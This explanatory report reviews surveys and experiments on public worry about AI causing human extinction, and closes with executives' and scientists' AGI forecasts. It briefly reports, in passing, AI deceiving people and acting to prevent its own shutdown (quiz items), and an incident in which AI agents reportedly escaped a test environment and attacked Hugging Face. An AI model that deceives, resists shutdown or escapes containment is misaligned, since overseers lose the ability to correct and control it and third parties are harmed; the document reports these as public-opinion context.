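In June 2025, 43% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Earlier that month, Pew Research Center (2025) asked people to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% called them high or very high. Pew then asked 1,515 of these people, about half, to give their main reason in their own words, with no suggested answers. It sorted the replies into categories, and a reply could count in more than one.

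| Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | Share |
|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% |
| Harm to the accuracy of information | 18% |
| Concerns over human control of AI | 17% |
| People will use AI for bad purposes, such as scams | 11% |
| Job loss | 9% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% |
| Unknown interaction with AI | 2% |
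| Harm to the environment | 2% |
| Inequality | 2% |
| General dislike of AI | 1% |
| Other | 6% |
| Unclear | 4% |
| No answer | 16% |

Pew asked only the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks as high. In the largest category, most people thought AI would make us dependent, lazy or less able to think (22% of those asked). Control came third, mentioned by 17% of those asked, or about 10% of all adults (0.57 × 0.17). Some of the people Pew did not ask may also worry about control, but someone who rates AI's risks as medium or low is unlikely to expect a catastrophe.

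### What people mean by losing control

Pew divided the control category into "AI taking over" (9%) and "No control over AI" (8%), but many of the replies in it were probably not about AGI. To illustrate the category, Kennedy and colleagues quote a man in his sixties who feared that society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI". He was worried that laws would not keep up with the technology, a concern that could apply to social media too. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which also groups control with regulation, Americans who called AI unsafe mainly said that it was inaccurate, that bad actors could misuse it, or that it lacked "sufficient control and regulation".

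"AI taking over" sounds closer to AGI, but it is ambiguous too. One teacher told Pew that curiosity and creativity were among the traits AI was "slowly taking over from us." She clearly meant that human abilities were eroding, and Kennedy and colleagues use her reply to illustrate this.

Even if every reply about AI taking over meant machines escaping human control, this would be the main worry of only about 5% of adults (0.57 × 0.09). The true share is probably lower, although Pew may have put a few such replies under "other" or "safety". Pew asked only for the main reason, so this share leaves out people who fear extinction but worry more about, for example, their children's schooling. Most of the 43% who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction must either have had a bigger worry or not have been thinking about extinction until YouGov mentioned it.

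### Choosing the likeliest causes of extinction

In August 2025 YouGov asked 1,128 adult US citizens which causes were most likely to lead to human extinction, and let them choose up to three from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth of the 11 named causes with 16%, but volcanoes and tsunamis had 15%, which is too close to be sure that AI ranked higher.

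People rank dangers differently when they have to choose between them. When YouGov asked about each danger separately in 2023, more people were concerned about AI (46%) than about an asteroid (37%), and a quarter were concerned about an alien invasion. In the 2025 question, which gave people three choices, asteroids were ahead of AI, and only 2% chose aliens, one point fewer than chose a zombie apocalypse. It is easy to say that one is somewhat concerned about aliens, but few people will use one of their choices on them. AI kept a much larger share of its support than aliens did, but a much smaller share than nuclear war, which fell only from 66% to 55%.

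Because respondents could choose at most three dangers, the share choosing AI also depends on what people think of the others. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change and 12% chose AI. Among Republicans, 12% chose climate change and 18% chose AI. The difference on AI is small enough to be chance, but Republicans may also have chosen AI more often because fewer of them used a choice on climate change. The result therefore doesn't show that Republicans fear AI more, and when YouGov later asked about concern, liberals expressed much more of it than conservatives.

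Because each person has only three choices, general gloom can't raise every share. The list therefore also helps show whether young adults are especially worried about AI or just gloomy about everything. Adults under 30 chose AI about twice as often as those aged 65 and over (21% against 11%), but an asteroid only about half as often (13% against 24%). In 2023 the young had been more concerned about both. At least some of their greater worry seems to be about AI itself.

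YouGov surveyed nine Western countries that month. According to its *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, between 9% and 16% of people in each country chose AI, with the United States at the top of that range, and between 53% and 65% chose nuclear war.

### Naming the causes without a list

The research organisation Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction over the next century, without giving them a list to choose from. It recruited them through Prolific between 31 July and 2 August 2024 and kept 1,452 after quality checks. A language model sorted the answers into categories, which the researchers checked by hand. They weighted the results by age, education, vote and other characteristics, and compared them with a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons chose up to three causes from a list.

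| Cause | Written in unprompted, 2024 | Chosen from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

(In the first column, nuclear weapons include other weapons of mass destruction.)

About 9% of Britons named AI unaided in the Rethink Priorities survey, roughly half the 17% who chose it from YouGov's list. The list's effect is probably larger than this difference, because nearly everyone in the Rethink Priorities survey filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's respondents chose about two causes each. AI therefore made up about 3% of the written answers (9 divided by 3) and about 8% of the choices from the list (17 divided by 2).

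Rethink Priorities suggests two possible reasons why AI did better on the list than in people's own answers. The idea may not occur to people, though they find it plausible once they see it, or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. Embarrassment seems less likely, since they were typing into an online form with nobody watching. The way answers were sorted may also have contributed. Nuclear weapons did better on the list too, probably because many people wrote "war", which Rethink Priorities counted separately. Some who wrote "technology" may likewise have meant AI.

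An earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to draw attention to such dangers, used the same kind of open question. Rethink Priorities reports that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI. Samples from three countries therefore gave figures of around one in ten. All three surveys are from 2024 or earlier, and there has been much more news about AI since, so a repeat might well find higher figures.

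### AI among the country's problems

All of these questions gave respondents a topic, either AI or extinction. For about 90 years, Gallup has asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without suggesting a topic. In 2025 it asked people around the world a version of this question. An average of 23% of adults across 107 countries named the economy, according to a Greek news report, Newsbomb's *Gallup*. That was more than twice the share for work, politics or security, the next most common answers. About a third of Americans named politics and government, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026). AI was not among the leading answers either worldwide or in the US.

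These results can't show whether people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe treat it as a priority. To find out, a pollster has to ask the same people both questions. The Argument, an American online magazine, did this in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain, its director of political data, found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely and 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

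| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not think so, or were unsure | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| All voters | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters ranked AI as a top issue. Among those who thought extinction likely, 7.4% did (2 divided by 27), compared with 5.5% of everyone else (4 divided by 73).

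These rates are imprecise because The Argument published whole percentages and the calculation depends on small differences between them. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the 2% in the top corner could be as low as 1% or as high as 3%. The rate could then be between about 4% and 11% among believers, and between about 3% and 7% among everyone else. Believers could have been anywhere from half as likely to three times as likely as other voters to rank AI highly. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, since 2% of the sample is only about 60 people.

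Even in the most favourable case, about nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. On the rounded figures, only a third of the 6% of voters who ranked AI highly thought it likely to end humanity, and the others presumably cared about jobs or something else.

This poll does not distinguish someone who would have put AI third from someone who would have put it last, so the title of Jain's article goes too far in stating that these voters "don't care".

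### Over a third in 15 countries

A Public First survey published the same month seems to show the opposite. The company polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). AI ranked ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between the great powers.

The number of issues each person can choose can produce most of such a gap by itself. In a typical question about national issues, from Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters choose the biggest issue from a list of 16 and then the second biggest. If people chose at random, each issue would be in the top two for 12.5% of them (2 divided by 16). If they could choose five, the figure would be 31%. The Argument's 6% is well below the first figure, while "just over a third" is only slightly above the second. GZERO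 Media does not report how many concerns Public First's respondents could choose or how many were on the list, so these figures are only illustrations.

The same set of opinions could produce both results. Suppose 2% of people would put AI first among the country's problems, 4% second, 8% third, 10% fourth and 11% fifth. A pollster who asked for the top two issues would report 6%, and one who asked for the top five would report 35%. The result also depends on how the list divides up the issues. A person worried about money may use several choices on inflation, housing and wages if they are listed separately. If the list combines them as "the economy", that person has more choices left for issues such as AI.

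The two polls also asked about different periods, one about today's problems and the other about the next five years. People asked about the next five years may expect AI to matter much more than it does now and some current problems to be over. This should raise AI's rank, but the five-year limit excludes fears about later years, such as superintelligence in 2050. "AI development" is also much broader than AGI risk. Differences between countries seem a less likely cause, because Americans and Canadians were the most negative about AI's effect on society.

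Loss of human control was among the most common fears in Public First's survey, along with job losses and misuse, and many people described AI that "takes control". This is better evidence that the idea occurs to people than anything in Pew's 2025 results. But "takes control" is as ambiguous as "taking over", and the two surveys are hard to compare without a percentage.

### Why the danger ranks low

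Much of the reason is that other problems seem more urgent. In April 2026, 74% of Americans called the role of money in politics a very big problem for the country, 73% the affordability of healthcare and 66% inflation, according to Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026). When people can pick only two issues, few will choose AI over these. But this can't be the whole explanation, because believers and non-believers pay the same prices. If believers took the prospect of extinction seriously, they should still have ranked AI highly much more often than other voters did.

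Weak belief would explain why there was so little difference. Many of the 27% may have had no settled view and said "likely" because the question made extinction sound plausible. Majorities in 2025 had agreed both that AI would surpass human intelligence and that it never would. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey of Americans also suggests weak belief. When asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, people most often answered about 1%, but the median was around 15%. Half gave at least that figure, which would be alarming if they meant it, yet only about 7% of Americans in the Existential Risk Observatory's survey thought of AI when asked what might end humanity. Beliefs about AI in general are not similarly weak. Kennedy and colleagues report that in June 2025, 36% of Americans thought AI had been made out to be a smaller deal than it really is, and 21% a bigger deal.

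A sense of powerlessness is less convincing as an explanation. It is certainly common: in the same Pew survey, 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their own lives. By coincidence, 57% also agreed that the world is moving too fast for them to keep up, in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). But people often give top rank to problems they can do little about. A third of Americans named politics and government in Gallup's survey, and hardly any of them can have felt in charge of it. Most people also think the government can do something about AI. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. (That question had no rival issues in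 it, which is why its figure is so far from The Argument's 6%.)

Jain favours remoteness as the explanation. He argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until AI affects their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly, as he thinks it did when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. The Argument's poll supports this, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which AI already affects most. But that finding concerns jobs, which people can see disappear, whereas they can't experience extinction in advance. Nobody has lived through a nuclear war between great powers either, yet over half of Americans chose nuclear war as a likely cause of extinction. Remoteness may therefore explain why AI is a low political priority, but not why so few people chose it from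 YouGov's list.

If Jain is right, alarming news should matter less than personal experience. The Argument finished its poll before the warnings about AI agents and human extinction that filled the news in September 2026. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities for the midterm elections at the end of October. AI may have moved up the list since The Argument's poll, but after a month of such headlines it was still not at the top.

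## Whether people who know more about AI worry more about AGI

Few people rank AI as a top issue, possibly because they know too little about it to be alarmed. If so, those who know more should worry more. The most direct evidence is a survey of 2,000 American adults that the consultancy Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, commissioned the survey. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) gives the full results, and *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarizes them.

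### Two descriptions and a quiz

The survey used descriptions instead of the terms AGI and superintelligence. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that can work towards complicated goals and match skilled professionals in many kinds of work. The seven examples included running a scientific project without human guidance, carrying out a multi-year business plan and drafting contracts. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including designing better AI and outmanoeuvring human organisations.

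Both descriptions named companies trying to build such systems and mentioned a controversy over whether anyone should. According to the description of superhuman AI, proponents expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". Respondents also read that many AI researchers thought the step from Expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks.

Bryson Gillette measured knowledge of AI by listing 16 capabilities and asking respondents whether AI already had each one, would have it within a certain number of years, or would never have it. Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate text, and that it could not feel emotions or run a successful company. Just under half knew that it could deceive people, and even fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown. Bryson Gillette then sorted respondents into three groups by how many questions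 they answered correctly.

| | All adults | High (12–16) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 100% | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Solving major scientific challenges is a good reason to develop it | 67% | 69% | 67% | 59% |
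| Superhuman AI should wait until it is safe and controllable, or never be developed | 64% | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Someone will develop superhuman AI | 67% | 77% | 66% | 54% |

Overall, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe. Only 5% wanted companies to go as fast as possible. About half (49%) expected Expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. These dates are much earlier than those in Public First's 2025 poll, where just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade. People may have guessed earlier dates because they were told that researchers expect a jump of months or weeks.

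The 31-point gap on extinction is far too large to be chance. With about 480 high scorers and 300 low scorers, the margin of error for the difference is about 7 points, or somewhat more after weighting. Bryson Gillette reports a margin of 2.2 points for the whole survey, the figure for a simple random sample of 2,000. It says it selected all respondents at random, but it reached them by text message and through a panel, and doesn't say what list they came from.

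### What the score may be measuring

The sponsor's interest and the wording of the descriptions are good reasons to distrust the overall percentages, but weaker reasons to distrust the gap between high and low scorers, because everyone read the same descriptions. Frightening descriptions would raise worry in all three groups, and could widen the gap only if they affected high scorers more, perhaps because high scorers read more carefully.

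The quiz is a bigger problem because some of its items are about dangerous behaviour. Suppose two people know equally little about whether AI can deceive people or resist being shut down. One finds AI sinister and guesses yes to both questions, which gains him two points, so he needs to get only 10 of the other 14 items right to reach the high group, while someone who guesses no needs 12. His worry would then have caused his high score. Bryson Gillette could check this by removing these items, rescoring everyone and seeing how much of the gap remained.

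Low scorers were also less likely to accept reasons either for or against building superhuman AI. On average, 50% of them accepted a given one of the six risks as a good reason not to build it, and 54% accepted a given one of the six benefits as a good reason to build it, compared with 75% and 62% of high scorers. Low scorers accepted human extinction and space exploration at nearly the same rate (48% and 51%), as we would expect if many of them were unsure or clicking carelessly. Someone who answers "not sure" throughout does badly on the quiz and also accepts no reasons of either kind.

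| | High scorers | Low scorers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI: average for six risks | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Superhuman AI: average for six benefits | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Expert-level AI: average for six risks | 70% | 53% | 18 points |
| Expert-level AI: average for seven benefits | 71% | 60% | 11 points |

If we treat the gap on benefits as a rough measure of this general reluctance and subtract it, about 17 points remain for superhuman AI and about 6 for Expert-level AI. The link between the score and worry therefore looks real for superhuman AI but fairly slight for Expert-level AI, which is closer to AGI.

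The question was easy to misread. Respondents rated "potential extinction of humanity" on a scale from a very good to a very bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI, and 23% called it a bad reason. Some of them may have thought the danger was too remote to matter, but others could easily have ticked "very bad" in a hurry because they thought extinction would be very bad. If low scorers made this mistake more often, they would appear less worried than they were.

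Another question in the survey avoids this problem. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. The share who answered above 80 was 67% among high scorers, 52% among moderate scorers and 30% among low scorers. This gap is wider than the one on extinction, so misreading can't be the whole explanation. The other objections still apply to this question, including the one about the quiz items.

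The groups also differed in age and education. Of the high scorers, 53% had been to college and 47% were 55 or older, while 78% of the low scorers had not been to college and 36% were under 35. In this survey, the people who wanted advanced AI halted or banned were older than average, so age may account for part of the link. In YouGov's 2023 poll, young adults worried more about extinction, but worrying is not the same as wanting a halt. Comparing high and low scorers of the same age and education would show how much of the gap remains.

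### People who use AI a lot, or say they understand it

People who scored well on the quiz were more likely to want Expert-level AI halted or banned, but people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were less likely to. When Bryson Gillette asked about unrestricted development of advanced AI, 46% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported it, as did 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning, 39% of daily AI users and 39% of low scorers on the quiz. Of the people who wanted Expert-level AI halted or banned, 58% said they had only a basic knowledge of AI or none, yet 71% of high scorers wanted a halt or ban.

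This is possible because high scorers used AI about as often as everyone else. Similarly, regular users in the Searchlight quiz did no better than others when asked how ChatGPT answers a question.

Some of the self-declared experts probably overclaimed or said yes to everything. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among AI and machine-learning workers. Unrestricted development was outside their top three, but 52% still supported it. At least 52% must therefore have supported heavy regulation, so at least 4% supported both, and the true overlap is probably a good deal larger. People who said yes to both may also have said yes to being an expert.

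But overclaiming can't explain everything, because other surveys find that people who use AI more are more positive about it. In Civiqs polling of over 10,000 Americans in 2025, the small group who used AI most often had highly positive opinions of it. The pattern is older than chatbots. In a survey of Americans, Zhang (2019) found more support for developing "high-level machine intelligence" among people with experience of technology.

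The best check is the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,320 adults from a probability panel. It was conducted in June and July 2026 with no campaign group involved. Heavy users were those who had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month.

| Expected effect of AI over the next ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
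|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for the United States | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Positive for education and skills | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were just as pessimistic about familiar concerns like jobs and privacy as people who had never used AI. But they saw more benefits, which made them less gloomy about the overall effect. Annenberg did not ask about AGI or extinction, so heavy users might be more or less worried than others about those.

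None of these surveys can show what causes what. If heavy users like AI more, using it may have won them over, or they may have liked it to begin with. Between February and July 2026, the share of non-users in the Annenberg survey rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of non-users expecting a negative effect rose from 46% to 54%. Some people may have turned against AI and stopped using it, or existing non-users may have become more pessimistic. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, so it could check which happened. Even then, the cause could remain unclear, because the same news story might change both a person's habits and their opinion. A correlation can rule out an explanation that predicts the reverse, but to find out whether learning about AGI makes people worry, researchers have to observe people as they learn about it.

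### A talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions.

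*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' anonymous estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies continued largely unimpeded. Attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than it was, since 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

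| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone (including one person who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

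Newcomers changed their estimates most, as we would expect if the arguments were new to them and convinced some. The fall among experts means little, because it comes from two people. The estimates attendees gave on arrival are more relevant to whether knowledge brings worry, and those who had heard a great deal about the argument gave estimates no higher than those who had heard little. But the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so people who knew the argument and thought it foolish had probably stayed at home. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

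Unlike a comparison of different people, a before-and-after comparison shows that the same people changed their answers. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up and 6 went down. Kestin and Soares report that this result is 3,734 times more likely under their best-fitting explanation than if rises and falls were equally likely, which makes chance a very poor explanation. But the result does not show that the arguments were responsible, because there was no control group of similar people who answered twice without hearing the talk. Attendees may have raised their estimates partly because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who plainly hoped they would. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and note that anonymity reduces the pressure but does not remove it.

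Another weakness is that the survey asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone surprised by the talk might well conclude that she had known only "a little" beforehand, while someone unmoved by it might feel he already knew the material. This could explain some of the pattern in the table. Asking about familiarity on arrival would have avoided the problem. As a control, half the audience could have given their second answers before the talk.

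### Headlines assigned at random

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments testing the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Between February and June 2024 they recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, mostly Americans, with 1,500 from Britain in the second experiment. They randomly assigned each person either to a control group that read nothing or to a group that read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. To keep the tone consistent across these groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

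Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, education, knowledge of AI and everything else before they read the headlines. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the headlines must be the cause. Neither the survey of quiz scores nor the Harvard study can support this kind of causal conclusion.

People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it than the control group did. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7% of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 points was not clearly distinguishable from chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the three or so that would look significant by luck even if none were true. Reading a few headlines with such warnings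 does seem to increase belief in the danger, but only slightly.

The evidence on distraction is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. The range calculated from its published p-value runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. If headlines about extinction make present harms seem less serious, the effect is probably very small. Participants in every group still rated present harms as more likely than extinction.

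Rating scales are also a weak test of whether long-term risks distract people from present ones. A participant can give extinction a 7 and biased algorithms an 8 without having to choose between them, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

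The experiments are reliable but narrow evidence on whether knowledge causes worry. Participants answered right after reading, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted a week. People also learn from headlines that somebody is warning of extinction, but not why an AI system might resist correction.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to press for safer AI, thinks campaigners may achieve more by talking about something other than extinction, even if people can learn to worry about it. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reported that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with the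 current rules by three to one. Yet respondents still ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A Swedish follow-up by Futurion (2026) found that people there were even more pessimistic about AI's effects than those in the original five countries, especially on unemployment and disinformation.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) set out Seismic's case that campaigners should start with jobs and children. They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And people engage most with what they can relate to their own lives, and a teenager attached to a chatbot is easier to relate to than a superintelligence.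 They argue that public pressure over jobs and children could bring in safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help prevent a catastrophe.

To test this, they showed 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four messages drawn at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling, with action such as signing a petition in mind. Each person therefore saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18), which was enough to rank all 18 without asking anyone to sort the whole list. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction ranked last.

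This method measures which messages people prefer over others. It can't show whether any of them would get someone to sign a petition, because participants weren't given one to sign and there was no control group that saw no message. Someone moved by all four messages on the screen still had to choose one as the least compelling. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could shift its average. One line about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the mental-health average, and without it that theme scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. A different set of extinction messages might have done better or worse. Results also varied by age, with extinction ranking fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

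The psychological argument has weaker support than the ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. If reminders of death mainly made people dismiss the danger, headlines about extinction should have lowered belief in it, but they raised it slightly in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. Nuclear war is also hard to fit with the argument, since the prospect of mass death helped build a large movement against nuclear weapons. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that when the television film *The Day After* changed opinions on nuclear war in 1983, people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. With that reply, their explanation depends less on fear of death and more on the lack of a past example for AI.

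Seismic's claim to have found groups that are ready to act also needs care. It divided respondents into 20 clusters by their answers to 15 questions about AI and society, then picked out five because their members were more worried and more inclined to civic action than average. The groups' worry and readiness to act therefore reflect how Seismic chose them. One of the five, "Tech-Positive Urbanites", complicates the picture of contented heavy users. Its members use AI avidly and trust it more than most people do, but they are also acutely worried about their own jobs.

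### A real example

If people dismiss extinction because nothing like it has ever happened, a real incident should make the warning more persuasive. The research company Engagious got an unplanned chance to test this in the summer of 2026. It was running dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a script. There were separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In late July, the script supported its warning about catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August sessions, details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' statements with this story.

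Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and what had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. They also began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This suggests that extinction is a poor message mainly when it comes without an example, which would qualify Seismic's advice without contradicting it. Seismic ran its test nine months before the attack. The August script followed Seismic's order, opening with jobs, children and privacy before moving to catastrophe.

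However, four evenings of focus groups are weak evidence. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it changed other things between the rounds. In the August script, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. A simple experiment would give half of a large sample the executives' warnings and the other half the story of the attack, and keep everything else the same.

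The idea of extinction by AI has become more common. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the latest results of an open question about the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share of Americans naming AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the most recent survey, after the Hugging Face attack. With 300 respondents, the margin of error for the latest change is about 7 points, so the 10-point rise is probably real, at least among people who take surveys on Prolific. The word "aware" is a little misleading, because someone who knows the argument about AI well but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely would count as unaware.

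The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and the summer's news caused the increase. That fits what Engagious heard in its focus groups, but a series of separate surveys can't distinguish the effect of the attack from that of better chatbots, executives' warnings or anything else that happened in those months.

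## What technology executives and scientists say about AGI risk

When Engagious tested warnings of catastrophe in July 2026, it quoted Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies building the technology they were warning about. A position on AGI covers at least four questions: whether AGI is near, whether it could cause a catastrophe, whether development should slow down, and what the speaker's own organisation is building. News reports often call such people "worried" or "optimistic" about AI, which leaves most of these questions unanswered. People combine the answers in almost any way. Someone may expect AGI in forty years and want strict rules today, or may see a one in ten chance of disaster and carry on building.

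A public statement shows what a person was willing to tell a particular audience on a particular date. It is weaker evidence of what they privately believe, and weaker still of what they will do. The fourth question is therefore a useful check on the other three.

### How soon they expect AGI

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has moved his forecast the most. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away, and in October 2026 he said two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His range therefore moved from 2030–2035 to 2028–2029. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) points out that reports differ on the figures he gave in between.

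Hassabis has proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Doing so is far harder than holding a conversation, the most common requirement for AGI among Public First's American respondents.

At Davos in January 2025, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, forecast that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years. Altman was less specific about dates, but wrote in a blog post that month, "Reflections", that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, discussed superintelligence rather than AGI in his July 2025 open letter, "Personal Superintelligence", and declared it "in sight".

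Two well-known scientists think the executives are taking the wrong approach to AGI. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, said repeatedly that year that nobody would reach human-level AI by scaling up LLMs. He has since founded a company to develop systems that learn how the physical world behaves. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and writer, took OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 as further evidence that bigger LLMs would not lead to AGI. However, Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, while LeCun opposed it.

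### How they describe the danger

Musk's statements are the hardest to reconcile with one another. In March 2025 he put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at 10 to 20%. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that the risk of a disaster was "not zero" but that he saw no way to stop AI's momentum. Even if a stop button existed, he said, perhaps people shouldn't press it, because the most likely result was unprecedented abundance for everyone. When asked, he said he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same chance of exploding. His interview remarks are translated from a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026).

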